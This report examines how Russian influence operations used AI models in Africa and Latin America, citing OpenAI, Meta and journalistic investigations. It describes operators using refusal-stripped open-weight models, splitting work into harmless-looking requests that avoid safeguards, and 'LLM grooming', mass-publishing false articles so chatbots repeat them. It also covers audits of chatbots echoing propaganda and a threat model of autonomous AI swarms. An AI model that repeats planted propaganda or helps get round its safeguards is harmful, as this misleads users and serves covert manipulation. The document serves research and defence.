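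Wack and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 880 American adults to find out whether the articles had become less persuasive. They randomly picked ten articles from each period, using only articles about the war in Ukraine so that the change of topics would not affect the result. After reading an article, participants rated on five-point scales how far they agreed with its main point and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible whichever period the article came from.

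The older articles were copied from The Gateway Pundit, RT and similar outlets, so the experiment compared a 2023 model with people who write partisan news for a living. The model did about as well, though a small difference could have gone undetected in a survey of this size. The participants were Americans reading English, so the result may not apply to French articles for readers in Bamako.

The change in sources matters more to Kolga's claim about language barriers than the survey does. The operators could only use articles already in English when they were copying and pasting, but once they had a model to translate, they could also take material from Russian-language state media.

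### Where AI entered the work

Much of the evidence on the next cases comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which can see what operators ask its models to do. Outside investigators rarely get such evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes two Russian operations and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The company had shut down the accounts of all five within three months.

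One of the Russian operations, a previously unknown one that OpenAI named Bad Grammar, posted short political comments on Telegram in Russian and English for readers in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. The other was Doppelganger, the campaign of cloned news sites that Kolga mentioned in his interview. Its operators generated comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes four clusters of accounts that they used, each with different habits, as separate teams in one organisation might have.

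DCWeekly's operators used a model to score candidate news articles for importance, and they accidentally published some of its explanations. The model gave a score of 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority because, according to its explanation, the story could affect public trust in government agencies. It is unclear whether a person or the software then made the final choice. Someone presumably still had to pick the outlets and define what counted as important.

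When DCWeekly's operators had a model rewrite an article, they told it what slant to use. Notes left in the articles refer to a context that "favors Republicans and Trump" and to a cynical tone towards NATO and American politicians. This is a simple form of localisation, fitting a story to the outlook of one group of American readers. Doppelganger's operators used models to write headlines and turn news articles into Facebook posts.

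Doppelganger also used models to translate and edit articles in English and French. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described a later case in which accounts, apparently in Russia, wrote about Germany's election for a Telegram channel and an X account, and also asked ChatGPT to translate short messages from Russian into German. Some messages seemed to be about when to post, and others mentioned payments. This suggests that the operation had German-speaking helpers and that its managers used AI to talk to them. A manager in Moscow could communicate with paid contributors in Africa the same way, without learning French or hiring an interpreter.

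CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, also used AI to invent staff. The network is linked to John Mark Dougan, the reported owner of DCWeekly. By June 2024, the American security company Recorded Future (2024) had found more than 1,000 invented author profiles on 120 new CopyCop sites.

AI helped much less with getting the material in front of readers. Bad Grammar's operators used a model to debug the code of a Telegram bot, so they automated some of the posting. They still struggled to find an audience and kept posting ungrammatical English, which OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) gives as the reason for the name. Some operators in the five campaigns posted the models' refusals by mistake, which a person reading the text before publication would have caught.

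OpenAI concluded that models let the operators produce more text with fewer language errors than they could have without them. None of the five campaigns relied only on AI, and OpenAI rated none above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The company has an interest in finding that its products did little harm, but others can check much of the evidence for these ratings because follower counts and reposts are often public.

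### Stop News and the African audience

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”*, published in October 2024, describes an operation partly aimed at Africa, unlike Bad Grammar and Doppelganger, which targeted neither Africa nor Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT accounts in Russia to write articles for websites that posed as African and British news outlets. OpenAI began investigating after reading about the operation in a threat report by Meta.

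Many of the French texts were about music and culture, especially in West Africa, and may have served the same purpose as DCWeekly's routine news. Others criticised Ukraine and France, for example over the Paris Olympics. The operators illustrated many articles and posts with brightly coloured, often cartoonish pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. They also had ChatGPT write advertising for businesses around St Petersburg, including a welcome page for a renovation company. OpenAI thought the pattern was consistent with a marketing company that offered influence operations as one of its services.

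Most of the X accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and the operation's Facebook and Instagram accounts had 2,100 between them. OpenAI nevertheless put Stop News in Category Three, because a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and other organisations had apparently announced partnerships with its British sites. VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the announcements. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two. A campaign can evidently fake the signs of reach used in the ratings, at least for a while.

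OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported in October that the operators had come back that year and turned to short videos. They typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a video script, and had the script translated into French. They then asked for hashtags and a description that search engines would rank highly. An AI-generated newsreader, made with another company's tool, presented many of the videos on YouTube and TikTok. For the most elaborate videos, the operators split a Russian script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write video-generator instructions for each. The French-language material praised Russia's role in Africa and attacked France and the United States.

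In a video praising Russia's Africa Corps, one French caption had "ces" ("these") instead of "ses" ("its"), which sounds the same. ChatGPT's written translation had been correct, so OpenAI inferred that the caption was transcribed from the audio and that nobody who knew French had proofread it. If so, the operators were publishing in a language that the people finishing the videos could not read well. This is direct evidence for Kolga's claim that AI helps Russia cross language barriers in Africa, although French is easy for language models. The operators supplied the original Russian text, so it must have come from somewhere other than this translation process.

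The videos found some viewers but hardly any wider response.

| Channel | Followers | Reach reported in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Africa-focused account on X | 172 | No post with more than four reposts |
| TikTok channel | About 1,900 | 5,855 likes for 56 videos; 63,300 views for the most popular |
| YouTube channel | About 1,900 | About 255,000 views for 50 videos |

OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared the YouTube videos or that the media had cited them. The view counts don't show how many viewers were in Africa.

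The clearest early example from Latin America in OpenAI's reports is a Chinese operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them. The articles criticised the United States, and news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, often on the same day. The operators may have paid for publication, since one site labelled an article as sponsored and the operators translated references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. The case is not evidence of Russian activity, but it shows that by late 2024 AI-written Spanish was good enough for established news outlets in the region to publish, though possibly for payment.

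### CopyCop's own models

OpenAI could close the Stop News accounts because the operators were using its service. An operator can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is the best-documented Russian case from these years. In May 2024 Recorded Future (2024) noted that Dougan, an American who lives in Moscow, acknowledged owning several of the new sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have since linked him to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and reported that it helped pay for his AI servers.

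Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) combines several clues about the models. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and said he had asked TASS for articles to train models further. Two months later, Recorded Future found that a server connected to him hosted a login page for software that people use to chat with models they run themselves. Code visible in his French television interview used Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own machine.

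A CopyCop article from February 2025 also contained a leftover sentence giving the model's knowledge cut-off as January 2023. Recorded Future concluded that the operators were probably using one of two versions of the fairly small, eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. The evidence that CopyCop ran its own models is strong, because it comes from both Dougan's statements and his equipment. The identification of the exact versions is closer to an educated guess, because models are often wrong about their own cut-off dates.

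Modifying a model to remove refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's modified model often failed to return text in the format that the publishing software needed. In one case its output was a request for more context, which the operators published as part of an article. Such errors help investigators because when operators stop using ChatGPT, OpenAI can no longer read their instructions, and outsiders have to rely on leftover text, server records and what the operators say in public. An absence of Russian cases in OpenAI's reports therefore doesn't mean that Russian operators have stopped using AI.

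Chinese companies also release open-weight models. In OpenAI's 2025 reports, these appear in the work of Chinese-speaking operators. One operator was developing a social media monitoring tool whose code relied mostly on Llama but also referred to Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model. Recorded Future found evidence that CopyCop used Llama. A Russian operator could run a Chinese model in the same way, but these sources don't document a case.

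On 1 July 2025 CopyCop's operators began using a group of sites under the name Truefact, an invented fact-checking organisation. Its African site, *Habari Afrika*, published in Swahili. Recorded Future had never seen the network use Swahili, Turkish or Ukrainian before, and thought the new sites showed how language models can help covert networks reach more people. Truefact also had web addresses for Mexico and Spain. The Turkish and Ukrainian sites still carried the design template's sample name, "The World Times".

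*Habari Afrika* shows that a Russian network was publishing in a major African language by mid-2025, very likely with AI, but it is weak evidence of a focus on Africa. In the same year, CopyCop's operators set up more than 300 sites, including at least 141 for French readers and 94 for Germans. When a model writes the text, adding another language takes little extra work, so an operator may add Swahili without any particular plan for East Africa.

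Most CopyCop sites existed to look like news outlets. Of 35 new sites for American readers, 29 had only republished other outlets' news, which Recorded Future believes an AI model had rewritten. The operators published the network's own fabricated stories on the other six or promoted those sites on social media. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and sometimes Dougan himself probably prepared the most damaging stories, using forged documents and interviews with supposed whistleblowers. Some of these stories also used AI. In April 2025, the network probably produced a deepfake video in which a 16-year-old girl accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. As far as the public evidence shows, people still decided whom to accuse and of what, and sympathetic influencers spread the stories.

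### False articles written for chatbots

In all these cases, AI helped operators make material for human readers. Operators can also publish false articles in bulk so that chatbots will repeat them, a practice often called "LLM grooming". Developers may include the articles in the text they use to train a model, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web to answer a question.

The main suspect is the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat. Re: Russia, citing DFRLab, describes it as hundreds of sites that spread pro-Kremlin material in more than 80 countries and regions. The sites copy their content from elsewhere. The German site regularly copied posts word for word from the Telegram channel in the German election case, so text from ChatGPT could end up among the sources for other chatbots. Researchers cited by 112.ua say the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or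 nearly 10,000 a day. Meduza (2025) reports that the non-profit American Sunlight Project thinks the network's main aim was probably to influence AI systems rather than human readers. The project inferred this from the network's behaviour, and no internal document has been cited to confirm it.

Several groups have tested how chatbots respond. Meduza covered an early audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and InternetUA reported on one by the British think tank Demos. The two most recent appear in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), and *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), the Estonian blog Propastop's summary of a study by NATO StratCom COE.

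| Audit | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network, put to ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated them |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin founded; 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported or reinforced the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them |
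| GDI, October 2026 | Contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage; 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| NATO StratCom COE, November 2026 | 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election; 18,263 answers from four AI applications | 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4% of Latvian answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences |

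These percentages don't form a trend, because each group asked different questions and counted different things. GDI chose topics on which it expected chatbots to do badly. NATO StratCom COE counted citations, and a chatbot can cite RT to correct it. Its Russian figure is also unsurprising, given how many Russian-language news outlets the Russian state controls.

Researchers also disagree about whether the volume of Pravda articles corrupts the models or chatbots use those articles only when they find nothing better. In the first case, chatbots should make mistakes even on subjects that reliable media cover well, while in the second the mistakes should cluster on obscure subjects. Ridl reports that researchers from Manchester and Bern, and later the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found support for the second explanation. Yet the institute's test produced more links to pro-Kremlin sources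 on NATO and peace talks than on Ukrainian refugees. Reliable media cover NATO and the peace talks extensively, so a lack of coverage can't be the whole explanation.

If gaps in coverage are a large part of the problem, languages with little online news should be especially vulnerable. A chatbot can also read an article in one language and answer in another, so a false story in French could reach someone who asks in Bambara even if the operator never translated it. NATO StratCom COE tested only Latvian, Russian and English, so it did not measure how often this happens in the languages of Africa and Latin America.

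## Africa in 2026: fake experts, sales pitches and paid AI subscriptions

In 2026 investigators documented three cases of Russian operators using commercial AI models for work on Africa. One used them to write opinion pieces, many attributed to an invented academic, another to draft proposals for interference campaigns, and a third to translate and summarise the local press. The cases add a good deal to the evidence from 2023 to 2025, but AI had a fairly narrow role in each. People still found the outlets, paid for space and ran the accounts that had an audience.

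### No Bell and the invented Dr Godsin

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT account, probably based in Russia, that wrote social media posts and long commentary articles about sub-Saharan Africa. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told the model that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, so OpenAI named the operation "No Bell".

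The lead came from Meta, which had found Facebook Pages posing as local news outlets in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. According to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the network started in August 2025, spent around $7,000 on advertising and had about 30,000 followers. Meta removed 29 Pages and 37 accounts. The operators had apparently bought at least one Page from an unrelated supplier, since "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5".

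The ChatGPT user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian, attributed to their manager, with edits and detailed comments on the drafts. At least two people were apparently reading the text, whereas the Stop News operators had let mistakes in French through. The user evidently knew enough English to get by, and English is an official language in three of the four countries, so they probably used the model more for writing than for translation. The case is therefore better evidence that AI makes text easier to produce than that it helps operators work in languages they don't know.

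Many of the long articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible sign that he exists. Neither the university's library nor Norway's national research database had any record of him. His photograph matched the profile of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian legal networking site.

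Code for Africa, an organisation that investigates disinformation on the continent, followed up in March. Its findings appeared in *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) in Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper. Vanguard had itself run articles by Godsin, which disappeared from its site after Code for Africa contacted it. The investigators confirmed 42 of the 53 articles and found that outlets had published them 77 times, on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Independent Media, South Africa's third-largest media group, accounted for 45 of the 77.

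Nobody has shown that ChatGPT wrote all of these articles. OpenAI describes some of them only as generated by the operation or published under Godsin's name. Godsin commented on an American security company in the Central African Republic in September 2024, almost a year before the Facebook network started. Whoever invented him may have begun with human writers or another model.

It is also unclear how most of the articles got into the media, though at least one appears to have been paid for. The South African, a news site, labelled its Godsin article as partner content and published it under the name of its own campaign manager. After the exposure, it removed the article and promised tighter control over paid content. Meta noted that the network's use of false bylines fitted earlier reports of Russian entities paying for articles in African outlets such as Pulse Live Kenya.

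The best-traced story was about Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. On 25 September 2025 two Independent Media newspapers printed Godsin's claim that the United States was secretly sending aid to the town after cutting aid to the country. The *Sunday Independent* retracted the article on 3 October. The story still reached a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers, and spread from there to Nairaland, a Nigerian forum. According to Vanguard, Microsoft's news portal MSN carried at least nine Godsin articles supplied by Independent Media. Neither OpenAI nor Code for Africa estimated how many people read the articles.

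OpenAI put No Bell at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, the category for operations that reach mainstream media. It saw little impact on Facebook, where one of the operation's Pages had some 3,000 followers and three new ones had almost none. The rating is based entirely on the articles placed in media outlets, and doesn't take into account whether an outlet ran an article because an editor liked it or because its sales department was paid.

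The operation tailored its material to local concerns. The user asked for content about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. Three articles from the operation or under Godsin's name accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get round export controls. The manager's detailed feedback suggests that people had a large say in this localisation. The user also tried to hide the use of AI by asking for text in the style of a human journalist and without em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing. In one article on a Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the dashes without repairing the sentences.

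Neither company named the organisation behind No Bell. Code for Africa tied Godsin to a wider Russian effort, partly because several of his articles followed stories from African Initiative, the Moscow news agency, within days. One pair of articles covered a demand that South Africa's ambassador leave the United States, but many writers would comment on a diplomatic row of that size. The overlap in September 2024 is stronger evidence, because few people were writing about an American security company in the Central African Republic. The Strategic Culture Foundation, a website under US sanctions, also republished a Godsin article word for word. Code for Africa considers this a "smoking gun", which is too strong because a site can copy an article without knowing who wrote it.

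Fake reporters and experts were promoting Russian interests in African media before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), produced with Code for Africa, covers 44 such personas that appeared in English- and French-language outlets between 2021 and 2026. Graphika has high confidence that 38 of them are fabrications. Articles by or quoting the personas appeared on 138 websites. Operators can use a language model to write a persona's articles, but they already had the method and many of the outlets. Some of the 44 came from CopyCop, which used African bylines and outlets to plant stories about Ukrainian and Western corruption that were not aimed at Africans.

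Meta's two accounts of its investigation give different impressions of how much AI mattered. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the network as targeting Africa with AI-generated content posing as grassroots news. According to the fuller threat report, the network's Pages mainly promoted real articles and channels that already suited the campaign. The network used AI for profile pictures, advertisements and some of the propaganda. The same report describes a second Russian network, which Meta attributed to the Moscow news aggregator Ruposters. It targeted about 20 countries, several of them in Africa, and its Pages had about 238,000 followers. Meta mentions short videos and fake diplomatic accounts in its description of this network, but not AI.

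### Fish Food and the Rybar proposals

Rybar, whose name is Russian for "fisherman", is a network of accounts on Telegram and X. Its main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The United States has offered up to $10 million for information about it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian propagandists* (2026).

In the February report that covered No Bell, OpenAI also described a group of ChatGPT accounts that supplied Rybar with content. It called this operation "Fish Food". At least some of the accounts were probably in Russia. The users typically wrote prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of the results appeared on Rybar's website and channels, which makes the connection fairly strong. One user also made promotional videos for Rybar with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

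This is a clear case of AI being used to put Russian material into other languages, but it provides little evidence about Latin America. OpenAI's example of published Spanish content is a Rybar text and infographic on a website named after Moorish Andalusia, which suggests an interest in Spain.

The main user also generated batches of short comments in English. OpenAI found exact matches posted by X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar, some of which appeared to be in different parts of the world. It could not establish how the comments had reached these accounts, which might belong to the operation or to people who received material from it. The accounts also sometimes posted content that OpenAI's models had not generated.

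The user once asked for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account.

| | Followers in January 2026 | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed post | More than 600,000 | More than 150,000 |
| Least-viewed post | 827 | 57 |

OpenAI concluded that an account's following was more likely than AI authorship to have determined a post's views. That is reasonable, since all the posts came from the same model and prompt. But the bigger account had roughly 700 times as many followers as the smaller one, while its post got about 2,600 times as many views, so reposts or the wording may also have helped. The batch contained no human-written posts, so it cannot show whether AI-written posts do better or worse.

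Rybar's work on Africa used AI to reach potential customers rather than the public. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify them.

In another prompt, the user asked the model to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The user also discussed an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon, and outlined options for Madagascar, including inflaming protests. The most ambitious project was estimated to cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that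 matched the proposals, and no sign that mainstream media had picked up the operation's content. It rated Fish Food at the top of Category Three because the content had spread widely across social media.

Some press coverage reported these plans as if they were already under way. Ukrainska Pravda wrote that the propagandists were building a network of agents and organising large events and protests, and that their campaigns targeted four African countries. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, kept to the contents of the prompts and described plans and a proposal. A sales document is written to impress a client, so it shows what Rybar was willing to sell, and perhaps what it thought a buyer would pay, but not that anybody bought it.

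### Politology after Prigozhin

Politology, the network that carried on after Prigozhin's death and calls itself "the Company", did have a buyer. Its workings became public in February 2026, after an anonymous source sent 76 internal documents, 1,431 pages in Russian, to the editor of the pan-African newspaper The Continent. Forbidden Stories, a journalism network that continues the work of threatened reporters, investigated the documents with several partners, including All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the research group INPACT.

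The partners compared the documents with earlier investigations and open sources, and consulted European security officials. Ivan Klyszcz, a specialist on Russia in Africa, says in All Eyes on Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026) that the language and formatting were typical of internal Russian documents. The leak covers 2023 and 2024, and the journalists obtained some later and especially sensitive papers separately.

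According to *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026), Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, met Sergey Mashkevich, the head of Politology, on 15 December 2023, less than four months after the plane crash. A questionnaire prepared for the meeting included a question about how the Company would spend the money it received by bank transfer so that it looked normal to Russian regulators. Five days later, two small Russian firms, Intertechtrade and JSC Inter, signed a contract. The SVR would pass money to Intertechtrade, which would pass it on to JSC Inter in amounts small enough to avoid attention.

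Those two firms can account for only a tiny part of the budget. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026), JSC Inter reported a turnover of 6.7 million roubles for 2024. Politology's budget for ten months of that year was about 660 million. Internal accounts show that nearly all the money arrived in cash. Peruchon and Layan (2026) acknowledge in *Propaganda Machine* that this makes a financial link to the SVR hard to establish. The case for SVR control therefore depends mainly on the questionnaire, the contract, the role of identified SVR officers and unnamed security sources. These fit together well, and the attribution is much firmer than for No Bell.

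The budget came to about $7.3 million for January to October 2024, close to $750,000 a month. The Central African Republic, Mali and South Africa received the most money. Rybar's most expensive proposal would have cost $50,000 a month. In May 2024 Politology had 98 people working in St Petersburg, Africa and Latin America. The journalists identified more than 60 of them, at least 17 of whom had worked for Prigozhin.

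Politology's methods were labour-intensive. Its staff surveyed 1,133 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo in June 2024 and 1,024 in Mali that August, so it could study its audiences without AI. A manager ordered fake Facebook accounts in names such as Aminata Djerma and Oumar Koudou, and asked for one name in Arabic script. Staff drafted laws, paid for graffiti and organised rallies. In a memo reported by Forbidden Stories, an agent in South Africa described a meeting with members of the ruling African National Congress that ended with Christmas presents for their families.

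In August 2024 Politology paid $340,000 for 516 articles, posts and videos in Africa and Latin America, or about $660 each. Peruchon and Layan found payments of up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article about Libya. Pulse Live Kenya, one of the outlets, told All Eyes on Wagner that it had labelled the articles as paid content. It also said that such orders often come through agencies, so it doesn't always know who is ultimately paying. At these prices, using a model to write the articles for free would save little unless Politology had also been paying a lot for the writing.

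Politology's own reports are a poor guide to its reach. Before Namibia's 2024 election, it circulated a forged letter alleging that Britain had secretly financed the opposition, and estimated that the story reached 1.7 million people on social media. Peruchon and Layan warn that the people writing such reports praised their own exploits, took credit for other people's work and glossed over failures. Politology has had failures in Bolivia, Chad and Angola. It sent seven specialists to Bolivia in July 2024 to help President Luis Arce, who has been in prison on corruption charges since December 2025, and it has since moved the team elsewhere. Chad arrested two of its operatives in September 2024, and Angola arrested two more men in August 2025 whom the government called members of the network.

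The first articles on the leak do not mention AI, but they describe a separate translation desk, one of seven desks under Mashkevich. In December 2025, the head office still had at least 52 project managers, consultants, analysts and media managers, according to Layan and colleagues. That headcount gives no sign that Politology was replacing staff with language models.

### The ChatGPT and Claude invoices

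On 7 July 2026, All Eyes on Wagner published *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude*, which gave evidence that Politology used AI. All Eyes on Wagner had obtained invoices from April and May for basic monthly subscriptions to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, each costing a little over €20. The billing address was in a central Madrid building where tourists can rent flats.

All Eyes on Wagner traced the two email addresses on the invoices to Artur Tevosyan through other accounts linked to them. It identifies him as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic, where the network works with local media and what remains of Wagner. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), published in May, had described a Politology campaign against international civil society in the country.

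One invoice carried the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the capital, until January 2026. Media affiliated with Politology began a smear campaign against him in March. A random ChatGPT customer is unlikely to have picked his name, so the name strengthens the identification, but it doesn't show that anyone used ChatGPT in the smear campaign.

OpenAI provided the most useful evidence because it had records that the investigators did not. After All Eyes on Wagner shared its findings, the company linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. A representative said the users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. This work fits the job of an influence coordinator in that country. Anthropic said it was investigating but had given no further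 information by publication, so nothing is known about what the Claude account did.

The invoices and OpenAI's statement together are good evidence that someone running Politology's work in the Central African Republic used ChatGPT for routine tasks in spring 2026. They do not show that AI wrote any propaganda published there, or that, as the headline implies, the SVR chose or paid for the subscriptions. A €20 monthly subscription requires only a bank card, so Tevosyan may have chosen and bought the tools himself.

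All Eyes on Wagner concludes that Politology has been integrating Western AI tools into its everyday information operations. The evidence concerns one coordinator, though the conclusion may be true of the whole network. The article also quotes Harouna Drabo, a journalist and expert on information warfare, who says that generative AI lets Russia produce propaganda on an industrial scale, but the uses OpenAI described were closer to the work of a press office assistant.

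Tevosyan did not need AI to read French, an official language of the Central African Republic. He studied in Lyon and apparently in Paris, translated a French book into Russian, and ran a translation business in Paris from June 2023 until the end of 2025. ChatGPT probably saved him time, but a colleague who did not know French could gain far more from using it in the same way.

All Eyes on Wagner points out that requests to summarise or translate news look harmless individually and would rarely trigger a model's safeguards. OpenAI connected these accounts to Politology only with outside help, and the No Bell investigation also began with a tip. An AI company may see thousands of people summarising African newspapers and have no way to tell which of them works for an intelligence service.

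### AI swarms, Mali and Ethiopia

All three operations depended on people giving instructions to a chatbot. A campaign that largely runs itself would be more worrying. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examined this danger for Africa in October. It defines a malicious AI swarm as several AI agents that keep up identities or roles over time, share information, adapt to feedback and pursue an influence goal with some independence from their operators. A large volume of AI-written posts doesn't alone meet this definition, nor does a set of fake accounts that repeat centrally written messages on a schedule.

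They divide AI-enabled operations into four levels. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the cases above.

| Level | What happens | Cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted production | People use models to write, translate, summarise or vary messages | No Bell, Fish Food, Politology |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Many accounts with distinct identities post aligned content, mostly under human direction | Possibly Fish Food |
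| Adaptive campaigning | Agents react to engagement, change messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision | None |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate aims and redistribute tasks | None |

Fish Food is a doubtful case for the second level because OpenAI could not tell who controlled the accounts that posted its comments. Schroeder and colleagues consider the fourth level speculative and found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale anywhere.

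Their paper is a risk analysis based on existing research, not a search of social media for swarms, so this finding alone would not be very reassuring. Meta, which can observe how accounts behave, independently reached a similar view. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, the company had not yet seen threat actors make extensive use of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Neither statement rules out small trials. A good swarm would also be hard for investigators to spot because it would look like a crowd of ordinary users.

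Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. They expect models to produce, translate and vary messages in bulk, while people contribute local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust. They note that models perform unevenly in African languages, which gives operators another reason to keep local staff. About 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was still the most widely used news source in the 38 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. A swarm of social media accounts could not reach most listeners directly, though it might influence the journalists and officials whose posts feed into broadcasts.

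Their example is Mali, where the army, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, foreign governments and contractors all promote their own versions of the war. Ordinary people report from places journalists cannot safely reach. In one survey the authors cite, about 68 percent of Malian journalists and media workers feared censorship or censored themselves. AI personas could imitate amateur war reporters in these conditions, but nobody has tested how easily. The authors chose Mali because they thought serious harm was especially likely there, and they say it is not representative of Africa. Their Mali case is a forecast and includes no example of a Russian swarm.

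In Ethiopia, the government is the main operator. During the 2020–2022 civil war, officials and their supporters ran Twitter campaigns for domestic and foreign audiences, with help from Ethiopians abroad. Later research describes a government-organised "media army" with paid activists and influencers. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could be added to this organisation, and to some extent it already has been. AI-generated images, videos, voices and music promoting Ethiopia's claim to sea access have circulated on X and TikTok, where former officials and pro-government accounts have amplified some of them.

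The authors think the most immediate danger in African states at war may come from domestic governments and their opponents rather than foreign powers. Kolga spoke only about Russia, which was natural in an interview about Russian propaganda. But an AI video that appears during an African election or war may well have been made locally.

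## Latin America in 2026: the Dark Clark operation

The best-documented Russian operation in Latin America in 2026 used ChatGPT mostly for office work. People in Russia posed as education officials in Peru, ran a research institute whose staff did not know who employed them, and claimed credit for stories that embarrassed Argentina's president. The main source is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October. OpenAI called the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who fronted the institute. It reached further than any other operation OpenAI has disrupted, though AI seems to have contributed little to its reach.

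### Reports for an unknown superior

OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location by routing traffic through another country. They wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Their targets included Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Much of the activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some aimed to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

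The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign content, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), from the technology news site Bot Mutiny. They also used ChatGPT to translate and edit material, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

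OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so the operators may have written other material with a model it doesn't run. The user behind No Bell, the operation with the invented Dr Godsin, had apparently experimented with Google's Gemini. But people seem to have produced much of what Dark Clark published.

Operators elsewhere also use ChatGPT for status reports. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day used it to draft internal reports. In February, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

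Such reports can therefore reveal work that the operators did without AI. In the Russian case, they provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's (2026) story for the American broadcaster NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

However, the people writing these reports wanted to impress their superior. OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had no part in, and warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. They even asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own work, according to the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* ("OpenAI uncovers a Russian AI campaign"). They also claimed responsibility for a false story about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine, and for rumours that Bolivian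 banks would limit cash withdrawals. Successes that appear only in these reports may be invented or the work of others.

### Bandera in the schools of Lima

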